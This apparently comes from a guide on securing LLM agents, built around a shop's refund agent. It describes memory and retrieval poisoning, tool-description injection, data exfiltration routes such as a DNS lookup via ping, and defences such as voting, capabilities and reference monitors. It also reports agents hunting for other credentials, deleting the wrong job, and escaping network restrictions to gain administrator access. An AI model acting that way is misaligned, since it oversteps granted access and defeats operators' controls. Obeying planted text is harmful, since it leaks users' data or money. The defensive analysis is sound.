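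TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes MINJA, a 2025 academic attack that uses ordinary questions to the agent. The attacker words the questions so that the agent saves a misleading record of how it handled them. On GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, the agent stored the record in more than 95% of cases, and the attack achieved its aim in more than 70%. According to a January 2026 paper on agents for electronic health records, MINJA was tested under idealised conditions. The attack can harm other users only if the agent uses records from one user's session in another's. If the refund agent keeps a separate memory for each customer, a dishonest customer can poison only their own, although a note such as "claims pre-approved" would still cost the shop money.

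A planted note can also promote a product. TechRadar reports a scenario from the security firm Forcepoint in which an assistant reads a web page about travel disruption. Text hidden from human visitors names a company as the official emergency booking service. The assistant saves this as a fact and recommends the company a month later, when the user's flight is cancelled. TechRadar adds that Microsoft has also warned of the problem. This differs from lawfully publishing praise of one's own company in the hope that AI systems repeat it, because the hidden text changes a record that the user takes for their own. The user may never notice, since the company might actually provide the booking.

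### Checking access before the model reads

Retrieval can also violate confidentiality without poisoning. If the software searches every document in the index regardless of who is asking, it can return passages the user has no right to read. Dehghantanha and Homayoun compare this to a long-known website flaw in which a visitor changes the record number in a web address and receives somebody else's record.

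The access check has to come before the passage enters the context window, because a model may reveal what it has read despite instructions to keep it secret. It can also leak a passage without quoting it, for example if its answer depends on a fact that only the passage contains. Under guidance reported by Help Net Security, an agent acting for someone should not be able to retrieve a record that the person could not open in the ordinary application. The guidance recommends using the company's existing access system, so that staff don't have to maintain a second set of rules for the agent.

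Accuracy depends on whether the software checks permissions before or after it searches. Suppose four of the five passages closest to a customer's question are for staff only. If the software picks the top five and then removes the forbidden ones, the model receives one passage. If it searches only permitted passages, the model receives five, though they may be less relevant than the four it left out. When the index holds copies of the permissions, an employee who loses access to a folder at noon can still query it through the agent until those copies are updated.

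The refund agent is harder to secure because it has the shop's access rights but acts for a customer who has almost none. Suppose a staff-only page lists the signs of a fraudulent claim. The agent needs this list to judge claims well, but a customer who saw it could word a false claim to avoid every sign. The shop could instead give the page to a separate program that examines the claim and returns only "normal" or "refer to a colleague". The customer might still work out some of the signs by submitting many claims, but could not get the page by asking the agent for it.

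### Controlling who writes and recording sources

The most direct protection against poisoning is to limit who can add or change passages. If only three editors can change the handbook, and each change needs a second person's approval, a stranger can't add the 300-day passage. The program that splits and indexes the documents needs the same protection. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include both this program and the index of a company's own documents in the trusted computing base.

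Requiring approval for changes delays corrections. A correction made on Friday may wait until Monday for approval, and the agent will apply the old rule all weekend. Many corpora can't work this way because they depend on text from outsiders, such as customers' emails or web pages. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate from earlier research that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. A shop could instead have its agent take deadlines only from the handbook and use customers' messages only as evidence of what happened to the goods.

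That division requires a record of where each passage came from. Forcepoint proposes a similar record for memory, in which each note would carry its source, whether the user confirmed it, and a risk score that rises if the text is written to influence future behaviour or names a supplier new to the agent. A note that contradicts an existing one would wait for the user's confirmation. This delays genuine changes, and a user who has to confirm many harmless notes may start to approve them unread. A source record also can't establish that a passage is true. It is most dependable after an incident, when the shop can use it to find and remove everything that arrived through a compromised account. Tracking labelled text through the model's later decisions is a separate problem.

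### Voting over isolated passages

All these measures can let a poisoned passage through. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which limits how much damage such a passage can do. The model answers the question once for each passage, with only that passage in its context. For a multiple-choice question, each answer counts as one vote, and the option with the most votes wins. A poisoned passage can control its own vote but not the others, whether it contains a false fact or a hidden instruction.

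This makes a mathematical guarantee possible. Suppose the software retrieves k passages and an attacker can insert up to k′ of their own, pushing out the k′ lowest-ranked genuine ones. Among the k − k′ genuine passages that remain, n₁ vote for the leading answer and n₂ for the runner-up. The attacker cannot change the result if

n₁ − n₂ > k′

If one of ten retrieved passages is poisoned, nine genuine votes remain. If those split six to three in favour of refusing a claim, the attacker can only make it six to four. If three passages are poisoned, seven genuine votes remain, and if those split five to two, the attacker can force a tie and the guarantee no longer holds.

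Editing a genuine passage does more damage than adding a false one. If an intruder changes 30 days to 300, that passage's vote can move from the correct answer to the false one, which reduces the correct answer's lead by two. To survive k′ such edits, the correct answer's original lead has to exceed 2k′.

The guarantee holds however the poisoned text is worded, even if the attacker knows the whole system. But it assumes a limit on the number of poisoned passages and enough genuine ones that bear on the question. If a handbook states the 30-day rule only once, the other genuine passages contribute nothing, and a single false passage would tie with the true one. Repeating important rules also helps here, provided the repetitions rank in the top ten.

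Given ten clean web passages, Llama 2 answered 79% of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly with no defence and 78% with voting. For 69% of the questions, the calculation guaranteed a correct answer whatever one poisoned passage contained. For about one more question in ten, the model answered correctly with voting but had no such guarantee.

Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" should count as the same answer. One version of RobustRAG collects keywords from the separate answers, discards the rare ones and has the model write a final answer from the rest. The free-text methods guaranteed correct answers to 26% to 38% of short questions. On longer biographies, the keyword version lowered one model's quality score on clean passages from 78 to 65 out of 100. Responses took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long with the defence. Xiang and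 colleagues tested questions that one passage can answer, but a question about a refund may depend on the deadline in one passage and an exception in another. With RobustRAG, the model would never read those two passages together.

Dahal and Xiong adapted the keyword version to tests in which the assumption fails, because all five retrieved passages could be poisoned. On HotpotQA, the system endorsed the false answer for 71% of the questions on which the judge gave a clear verdict. A later method, *PRA-RAG* (2026), compares vectors for different combinations of passages and chooses a point that covers the majority of them. It has its own mathematical bound and loses little accuracy on clean passages, and PoisonedRAG reportedly succeeds against it in as few as 1% of cases. It still relies on a majority, so it doesn't help when most of the retrieved text for a question is false.

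### Expiry and rollback

Expiry limits how long a poisoned text can do harm. If the assistant in Forcepoint's scenario had deleted unconfirmed notes after two weeks, the false booking service would have been gone from its memory before the flight was cancelled. The assistant would also have lost genuine preferences that the user mentioned only once. A shop could keep notes about a customer's preferences for a year, since a wrong preference does little harm, and delete notes about payments when the claim closes, since the order system already holds the payment records. Expiry suits a handbook less well because an old rule may still be in force. Having an owner confirm each page at intervals is safer than letting the software delete it.

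Rollback restores an earlier version of the corpus or memory. It requires copies that the attacker couldn't alter, and the guidance reported by Help Net Security recommends unchangeable backups in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach. It also requires knowing when the poisoning began. If the shop finds the false deadline on Friday and restores Monday's handbook, it loses every genuine correction made since Monday, perhaps including a product recall. If the false deadline entered the handbook before Monday, the restored copy contains it too. A history of individual changes lets the shop remove only the harmful ones, but somebody has to review them while the agent waits or works from old rules.

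The index and the memory need the same treatment as the documents. Restoring the handbook changes nothing for the agent until the software rebuilds the vectors and passages that the agent searches. Even then, any note the agent saved while the false page was live, such as "cracked goods: 300 days", stays in its memory.

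## Tool permissions and delegated authority

A false deadline in the handbook or the agent's memory costs the shop money only because the agent can issue refunds. If the agent could only draft replies, an employee could correct the error before the shop paid a refund. The damage an attack can do depends on which tools the agent can use, which records it can use them on, and in whose name it acts.

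### How an agent gets the power to act

The model's context window contains a definition of each tool, which gives the tool's name, description and arguments. A refund tool might take an order number, a card and an amount. Many agents get these definitions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools. The agent's software requests the definitions from each server and later sends it the model's calls to those tools.

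The agent's authority comes from a credential rather than from the tool's definition. The payment system pays only if the call includes a valid credential, such as a password, a key or a token (a string of characters that stands for a set of rights). The credential's scope is the set of operations and records it covers. According to *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026), the June 2025 MCP specification requires servers hosted for several customers to use OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access without giving it a password. But *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) cites a survey of 7,973 remote MCP servers in which about 41% had no authentication, though some of these may offer only public information.

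A valid credential doesn't show that the organisation wanted a particular action. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent is allowed to pay this supplier, and the price is within the agent's spending limit, but renewing would go beyond its task because it would commit the company to a contract.

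OpenAI also recommends giving each agent an identity separate from any employee's, which identifies the software, the running copy, the task and the session. The shop's log could then record that the refund agent paid 80 euros while handling a particular customer's claim, rather than only that a shared "payments" account paid 80 euros.

### Whose rights the agent uses

The shop could supply the agent's credentials in three ways.

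| Design | In the refund agent | What a thief could do with the credential | Whom the payment log names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | One permanent key for all refunds | Refund any order until someone replaces the key | The shared account |
| A user's full rights | The login of the clerk the agent is helping | Anything the clerk can do, including work unrelated to refunds | The clerk, even for refunds the clerk never saw |
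| Narrow, short-lived credential | A token for one refund of up to 80 euros on order 1001, valid for five minutes | Refund that order once | The agent, the claim and the customer |

The shared account is the easiest to set up and the most useful to an attacker. Borrowing a user's rights works better for an assistant that searches an employee's documents, because the assistant can't open anything the employee couldn't. It works badly for the refund agent, because the customer has no right to issue refunds and the agent would have to borrow a clerk's login, which covers far more than one claim.

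OpenAI describes issuing a narrow credential in two steps. When a task begins, the software creates a task token, which records who started the task, which agent is running it and what it is for. A credential service then exchanges this token for a short-lived credential that covers one resource and one kind of action. The credential stays out of the context window. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include credential issuance in the trusted computing base because an intruder who controls it can grant themselves any right.

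Narrow credentials cause more interruptions. For example, a token limited to order 1001 won't cover an item that turns out to have a different order number. OpenAI advises pausing for a new decision in such cases instead of silently widening access, but staff who face many pauses will be tempted to issue broad rights from the start. Stopping an agent requires both ending its task and cancelling its token, because the token may remain valid elsewhere after the task ends, and cancelling it doesn't halt work already under way.

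A narrow credential offers little protection if a broader one is within reach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's log of internal incidents. An agent's login failed partway through a task and, with no attacker involved, the agent began searching settings and configuration files for other tokens. An organisation that introduces narrow tokens should therefore remove the old permanent key from any machine the agent can search.

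### The confused deputy

The refund agent acts on requests from people who have fewer rights than it does. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* shows what can go wrong through an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, kept usage statistics in a system folder, so staff gave it permission to write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the billing records were lost.

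Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user and the system folder, and its lack of any way to specify which one applied when it opened a file. Checking file names would not have solved this, because users sometimes had good reasons to write to other folders, and staff would have had to update a list of forbidden files whenever they added a new one. Tymshare gave the compiler a command for switching between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

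The refund agent is in the same position as the compiler. The shop's credential lets it read every order, while a customer may see only their own. If a customer enters a neighbour's order number and the lookup tool checks only the shop's credential, the agent receives the neighbour's name and address and may repeat them in its reply. An honest typing error is enough to cause this, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection could be a confused deputy. Injection adds to the danger because it can change how the agent uses its rights, whereas the compiler used its rights only as its code prescribed.

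### Capabilities and the choice that remains

Hardy's solution is the capability, a reference that identifies an object and carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply one for the output file. A user without the right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to supply, and giving the compiler only the file's name would not let it write there.

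In the shop, ordinary software could create a capability when a logged-in customer opens a claim. It would fix the order, the card that paid for it and the largest possible refund:

refund(order, card, amount) becomes refund₁₀₀₁(amount), with amount ≤ 80

The model can now choose only the amount. If a message mentions order 1002, the agent has nothing with which to act on it.

But suppose the customer has three recent orders and hasn't said which one contained the kettle. The agent needs capabilities for all three, and a misleading message could get it to refund a lamp that arrived intact, even though every right it used was properly granted. The compiler's programmers could decide in advance which capability it would use for statistics and which for output, but in an agent the model makes that choice each time, based on text that an attacker may have written.

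An agent can also choose badly without an attacker. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent found the job with the most similar name on a shared computer cluster and tried to delete it. Capabilities limited to the user's own jobs would have protected colleagues' jobs, but not the user's other jobs.

Someone or something also has to decide which capabilities a task needs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts agents with phone apps, whose developers can request permissions for a known purpose before installation. An agent's user sets the task in conversation and may change it halfway through. Refund claims are similar enough that ordinary software can assign the capabilities. For an assistant asked to "sort out my trip", a model may have to select them, and an attacker could mislead that model too.

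### What tools can do together

Suppose the shop has not yet introduced capabilities, and the lookup tool can read all orders. An attacker files a claim containing text that convinces the model it must compare the claim with other customers' recent deliveries and send the result to a courier's address. The agent looks up the orders and emails the customers' names and addresses to the address in the claim. Each call is within its tool's permissions because the shop approved one tool for reading orders and another for writing to people outside the company.

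The leak requires private data, text from an untrusted source and a way to send information out. The table below shows where the refund agent has each of these, and which of its parts can change something in the shop's systems.

| Part of the agent | Private data | Untrusted content | Sends information out | Changes records or money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with the customer | No | Yes | Yes, in replies | No |
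| Order lookup | Yes | Yes, in delivery notes | No | No |
| Refund tool | No | No | No | Yes |
| Email tool | No | No | Yes | No |

The agent has a property if any of its parts has it, so the shop can label each tool once instead of examining every combination. The first two rows already contain everything needed for a leak. Removing the email tool would therefore not prevent one, because the attacker is the customer and could receive the addresses in a reply. Limiting the lookup tool to the customer's own orders would stop this leak.

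Willison (2025) named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. One of his examples is GitHub's official MCP server, which connects agents to the code-hosting service. It could read public bug reports that anyone can file, read private projects, and publish proposed code changes, so one product supplied all three elements. Willison notes that suppliers usually fix such flaws by closing the outward channel. They can't do this for users who combine tools from different suppliers, which he thinks MCP encourages.

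The channels through which an agent can send data out are also hard to list. Claude Code once asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before "ping", which tests whether another computer responds. Ping first looks up that computer's name on the internet. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how instructions hidden in a code file got the agent to put secret keys into such a name, so the lookup sent them to the attacker's server.

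The trifecta concerns stolen data, so it misses a wrongful refund, which needs no leak. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers both. It says that until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

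An agent that needs all three must not act without a person's approval or another reliable check. The refund agent has all three. It has to read customers' messages and needs order records to judge claims, so the shop would have to control the payments and replies. The shop's policy check could replace a person only for what it can verify, and it can't verify the condition of the kettle.

In *New prompt injection papers*, a post from November 2025, Willison welcomed the fact that Meta's guidance covers changes made by an agent as well as data leaks. He later added the objection that Meta's diagram marks an agent as safe if it reads untrusted text and can change things but has no access to private data, even though such an agent can still do harm. For example, an attacker could get an agent that edits a shop's public website to post a false recall notice.

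Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't replace least privilege and doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or false statements. The rule also applies only within a single session, but memory can carry an attacker's text into the next one.

### Tool descriptions as assets

The model chooses tools by their descriptions, so changing a description can change its decisions. In MCP, the supplier's server provides the description, which can be any length, and can change it after the customer approves the tool. Wang and colleagues, who built MindGuard, call a poisoned description a modern form of the confused deputy problem, because it gets the agent to misuse a tool that the supplier has no right to use.

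In April 2025, the security firm Invariant Labs documented an attack on Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor. According to Shaikh and Montaruli, hidden instructions in a tool's description caused both products to send out data. This was a demonstration by researchers, not a theft from users.

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large measurement of attacks through poisoned tool descriptions. It used 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and 1,348 test cases, each with a poisoned tool added. In one type of case, the poisoned description was disguised as a rule for secure routing and was meant to make the agent send the user's email to the attacker's address. Across 20 model configurations, attacks succeeded in 36.5% of cases on average, and in 72.8% with OpenAI's o1-mini. Every configuration refused less than 3% of the time. Commands copied from older prompt-injection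 tests almost never worked in a tool description, apparently because they didn't say when the agent should carry them out. The models are now old, and the test counted the tool calls they proposed without running them.

In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested combinations of 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 set-ups (11 software frameworks for building agents and one direct connection to the model). They planted a fake secret among the agent's files and set up a server to record anything sent to the attacker's address. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the combinations that gave a result. The success rate was 0.4% for Claude Fable 5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4% for GPT-5.5 and 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro.

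The secret reached the recording server in 255 of these 2,113 successes, which is 2.8% of all results. In the other successes, the agent made the attacker's call but the secret did not arrive. The 2.8% figure probably underestimates real leaks, because in about half of the successes the agent called a tool on the attacker's own server. In this test that tool only noted the call, but a real attacker's tool could have kept any data sent with it.

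None of the frameworks deliberately checked tool descriptions, and attacks succeeded between 23% and 26% of the time in nine of the 12 set-ups. The rate for Pydantic AI was 16.6%, because it rejects a second tool with the same name and so blocked attacks that imitated a legitimate tool. The rate for AG2 was 4.6%, because its software rarely completed the outgoing call. The choice of model usually mattered more than the choice of framework. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only ten combinations, but in four of them it identified the text as a prompt injection and still made the call.

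The attack texts were fixed and drew on published techniques, which may have appeared in newer models' training data. The low rates are therefore weak evidence of security against attackers who adapt.

The shop can protect tool descriptions with the same review and hash comparison as system prompts. If a description changes, the shop can block the tool until someone has read the new version. Shaikh and Montaruli also tested an automatic scan for suspicious wording. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions, six of them because they legitimately mentioned a related tool.

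Software suppliers mostly consider this someone else's responsibility. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected them all. The makers of LangChain, a widely used framework, replied that their library should pass on a server's information unchanged. Microsoft replied that the attacker must already control the MCP server, and that Microsoft's documentation describes such servers as trusted. Microsoft's answer is fair for a server that runs on the user's own computer, where a malicious program can usually do harm directly. It is less convincing for a remote server that supplies exchange rates, because that server can reach the shop's orders only by misleading the agent.

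### Approval by a person

The shop requires a colleague's approval for refunds above 200 euros. The effectiveness of this check depends partly on what the colleague sees. The message "Allow refund tool?" gives them almost nothing to judge. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, which here are the amount, the order and the card receiving the money.

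The software should take these details from the proposed call and the order system, not from the agent's summary, which an attacker may have manipulated. Anthropic applies the same principle in Claude Code, where a reviewer model checks actions before they run. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

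The approval also has to apply to one exact action. Suppose the colleague agrees to refund 350 euros for a coffee machine, and the agent then proposes sending the 350 euros to a different card. If the software has recorded only "approved", the payment may go through. A safer design computes a hash of the tool's name and all its arguments when the colleague approves. The payment tool then accepts the approval once, and only for a call with the same hash. Changing even one digit of the amount or card number would require a new approval.

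Automatic reviewers can also misjudge what a user's general consent covers. Claude Code's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. In one example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

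People often approve permission requests without checking them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of requests, up from 93% in the company's earlier account. Most requests are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew that researchers were evaluating them but not what they were measuring. During a coding session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

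The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than developers at work. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing manual approval in its own product. But neither fact easily explains the decline within sessions, which suggests that frequent requests make people less attentive.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule that lets it run some commands without asking for approval. Most of these rules were very broad. Many allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything.

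Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, against 3% of single permission requests. They may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous, so this is weak evidence that people notice danger more often when they review a whole plan. Still, the experiment gives the shop a reason to keep approval requests rare. If 40 of the 600 refunds that the agent approves exceed 200 euros, a colleague has time to compare each of those 40 with the order and the customer's photographs. If the same colleague had to review all 600, they would probably review those 40 less well.

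## Agent policies and their enforcement outside the model

A colleague can review a 350-euro refund only if the payment waits for the review. The shop could ask the model to wait, by writing "do not refund more than 200 euros without approval" in the system prompt. The model will usually comply, but training only makes obedience likely. The shop could instead put the rule in the refund service, the program that sends payments to the bank:

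if amount > 200 and there is no approval, reject

When the model proposes a 201-euro refund without an approval, the service rejects the call, whether the model misread the prompt, followed a planted instruction or miscalculated. The sentence in the prompt is still worth keeping because it makes the agent less likely to propose refunds that the service will reject.

Now suppose the shop adds a goodwill rule, "refund only if the customer was treated unfairly". The order system has no field for unfairness, so a programmer could substitute conditions that software can test, such as a delivery more than 14 days late or two unanswered emails. The software would then be enforcing a different rule, because a parcel may be late when the customer gave a wrong address, and an employee can treat a customer unfairly while answering every email on time. Alternatively, the service could require a colleague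 to confirm the unfair treatment in a field that the agent can't edit. The software would then enforce only who decides whether the treatment was unfair.

### The reference monitor

The check in the refund service is a small reference monitor, a concept from a 1972 study that James Anderson wrote for the US Air Force. A reference monitor must mediate every action, so that no route to the payment system bypasses it. The programs it constrains must not be able to tamper with it or its rules. It must also be small enough to verify. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* places the monitor and the policy in the trusted computing base and leaves the model outside.

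Suppose a customer bought two lamps for 300 euros and reports that one arrived broken. The call passes through the monitor as follows:

1. The model proposes refund(order = 1001, amount = 150). The agent's software holds no payment credential, so it has to send the call to the refund service.
2. The service checks the form of the call. It needs an order number and a positive amount in euros, and rejects anything else, including a sentence such as "please pay the customer for the lamp".
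3. The service looks up who placed the order, what it cost and how much the shop has already refunded. It takes these facts from the order system and ignores what the model or the customer wrote about them.
4. The service applies the rules to the call and the facts.
5. It makes the payment, records the decision and returns the result to the model. After a refusal it would return the reason, so that the agent could correct the call or tell the customer.

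An article published by O'Reilly explains that the form of a request matters because only another language model can interpret free text, and an attacker may fool that model too. A model can still extract the amount from a customer's email, as long as the service checks the result against the shop's own records.

Some rules depend on earlier actions. To stop an agent from paying four refunds of 150 euros on one 300-euro order, the service can require

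r + R ≤ p

where r is the proposed refund, R is the total already refunded and p is the price. The first two refunds pass. The third fails because 150 + 300 is more than 300. The service has to check and update R in one indivisible step, since two calls that arrive together might otherwise both find R = 150 and both pass. *VIGIL* (2026) has a policy language for conditions on the order and history of a whole run, such as a refund that must follow a lookup. These rules also need complete records. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replayed recorded agent runs against several policies and found that the contents of the record mattered as much as the power of the rule language. If the shop's staff also issue refunds by hand in another system, R will be too low.

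### Where the check sits

Every refund goes through one service, so the shop can check them all there, but an agent that can run any program has many more ways to act. Errico describes four places to put a check, each of which misses different actions.

| Place | What the check can inspect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway between the agent and its tool servers | Tool names and arguments | Local tools and direct network connections |
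| Inside the agent's software | Also the user's request and earlier steps | Actions that don't use the instrumented tool calls |
| The operating system's core, or kernel | Files, programs and network addresses | What an action means, and for which task |
| The supplier's systems, for a rented agent | Whatever the supplier passes on | Any route that the supplier left unchecked |

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) measured some of these gaps. It replayed 15 fixed actions without a model and compared each control's log with a separate record of what the operating system did. A gateway combined with checks inside the agent's software covered all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which included file writes and direct network connections, took effect unchecked. ActPlane, a control in the kernel, covered seven of those eight actions and none of the tool calls. Together the controls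 would have covered 14 of the 15 actions. These proportions depend on the actions chosen, so they don't show how often real agents avoid checks. A check may also make the wrong decision about an action that reaches it.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident at OpenAI during internal evaluations run with some of its models' safeguards switched off. Restrictions blocked the agents' direct connections to the internet, but a shared service for software packages could make outside requests on their behalf. Agents used it to get around the restrictions, compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker directed them. The paper argues that this was a failure to mediate every action and doesn't prove that containment is hopeless, though it concedes that containment is difficult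 to build and test, particularly when it relies on large, general-purpose services.

### Policy languages in current systems

Errico's specification, Autonomous Action Runtime Management, lets a rule refer to both the proposed action and the session so far. Each rule has a condition, a decision and a priority that settles conflicts. One of his examples, in plain words, reads:

if the tool is email, the recipient is outside the company and the session has read personal data, then deny (priority 100)

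The refund agent couldn't use this rule unchanged, because it reads customers' order records before it replies to them, and they are outside the company. The shop would have to permit emails to the customer who placed the order.

Errico's specification also requires the system to defer an action if a rule needs a fact that the session doesn't yet contain, or if two rules of equal priority conflict. If nobody resolves the matter in time, the system refuses the action by default. If the policy check itself fails, the system must not let actions through, so an outage would also delay legitimate refunds. Errico estimates that checking fixed rules takes less than a millisecond, and that comparing an action's meaning with the user's request could add tens to hundreds of milliseconds. The specification can help buyers decide what to ask, but Errico ran no experiments, so it doesn't show how many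 attacks such a system would stop.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built and tested a system with a simpler language, whose rules cover only tool names and arguments. For the cracked kettle, a policy might contain this rule:

allow refund when order = 1001 and amount ≤ 80

A program applies the rules without a model's help. It tries "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that matches neither. Because nobody could write such rules by hand for every task, a model writes them from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent adopts a new policy P′ automatically only when

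A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

In words, P′ must not allow anything that P blocks. An SMT solver, which determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, looks for a counterexample. Lowering the limit from 80 to 50 euros passes this test. Raising it from 80 to 90 fails because the new policy would allow an 85-euro refund that the old one blocks. Progent then requires approval.

With GPT-4o as the model, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another set of simulated agent tasks, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without Progent. But in these runs Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the solver's test blocked nothing. The low rates therefore show how well GPT-4o wrote policies, not how much the guarantee adds. On AgentDojo, the initial policy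 alone reduced the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed that policy and every expansion, the rate fell to zero.

Expansions made up only 6% of policy updates, so reviewing them took little work. That share may be higher on other tasks. Xiang and colleagues point out that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy, whereas an agent looking for a software fault may need new permissions at every step. Progent also needs extra model calls to write and update policies, which add a delay that Shi and colleagues do not quantify.

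Shi and colleagues excluded attacks that steer an agent from one legitimate hotel to another, since a rule about tool calls can't tell the right choice from the wrong one. Such a rule also can't tell the refund agent whether a claim about a cracked kettle is false. They also assume that the user is honest, so the model can safely derive a policy from the user's request. The refund agent's user may be the attacker, so the shop would have to write its refund rules itself.

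A rule about arguments is also of little use when the tool is a command line, because a command such as "run report.py" doesn't show what the program will do. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back its network requests and records its system calls. If the policy allows everything the command did, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

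In the main example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the same file and issues the upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, although the commands are identical, because it tracks what the file contains. Tests on two sets of programming tasks included 344 attack runs and 1,590 harmless ones. Tether stopped every attack that the researchers counted as within its scope, and wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs in one set and 5.0% in the other. The scope excludes attacks that break no rule about files, networks or privileges and are harmful only because of their meaning.

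*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that small checks before each action can increase the number of tasks an agent completes, by blocking wrong database changes that the agent couldn't repair later. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), however, found no significant effect from the checks it measured on a set of simulated customer-service tasks. A shop should therefore test its rules on its own claims before expecting a gain.

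### Turning sentences into rules

All these systems enforce the policy they receive. Most organisations' rules exist as sentences in prompts, contracts and handbooks, and someone has to translate them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* states when a translation is correct:

N(a, x) = P(a, x) for every action a and every reachable state x

N is the verdict of the natural-language rule, and P is the verdict of the formal policy. The state x includes everything relevant to the decision, such as the order, earlier refunds and approvals.

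The 200-euro rule already fails this test, because any customer can bring about a state in which the sentence and the program disagree. Both reject a single refund of 201 euros. But suppose the customer with two lamps gets 150 euros for one and then claims another 150 for the other. The program allows both payments, because each is below 200 euros and the total doesn't exceed the price. A finance manager who wanted a person to review large refunds would probably have required approval for the second.

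Nobody can run this test directly on every case. A solver can compare two formal policies because each has an exact meaning, but two managers may disagree about whether the 200 euros apply to a payment, an order or a customer. An automatic procedure that interprets the sentence can also get it wrong, so its result on whether the two versions agree is only probably correct. Running both versions on past claims will find some disagreements but can't rule out others.

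The paper divides what remains into three open problems. Grounding means tying the words of a rule to what the software can observe. "Damaged" might mean that the customer says so, that a photograph shows a crack or that the courier recorded an accident, and each choice gives a different policy. Checkability concerns restrictions that would make the comparison more reliable. For example, the shop could make managers fill in a template, "up to [amount] per [payment, order or customer] without approval". This would force them to specify the scope, but would also prevent them from expressing rules the template doesn't cover. Synthesis is the translation itself. A good translator would come with a limit on how far its policy can diverge from the original, and could revise the policy as the task or the rules change.

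*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) automates part of this work by translating system prompts, tool definitions and policy documents into Cedar, an authorisation language from Amazon. A conventional program checks the syntax, the permitted fields and whether any rules contradict each other. A separate step compares the policy's meaning with that of the original, and the system repeats the process until the policy improves. If 200 euros is mistranslated as 2,000, the policy is still valid Cedar, so only the comparison can catch the error.

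When a policy's rules are formal, its designer can prove properties of it mathematically. Tether's policies are written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, so a designer can prove that a policy never allows network access after the agent has read a sensitive file. The shop could use the same method to prove that no sequence of calls refunds more than an order's price. Someone still has to choose the right property to prove, and the proof holds only if the monitor correctly identifies what each action did.

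### Who may change the policy

Once software enforces the limit, anyone who can edit the policy can change the limit. Errico counts both the stored policy and the process of writing it among the components the system must trust. In the shop, finance owns the policy, and a second person in finance should review each change. Version histories and signatures protect a policy as they protect a prompt. Because the policy is formal, the solver that Progent uses on model-written updates could also compare a person's edit with the previous version. If someone changed 200 to 2,000 in a long file, the reviewer would receive an example, such as "a refund of 201 euros without approval is now allowed", which is harder to overlook than an extra zero.

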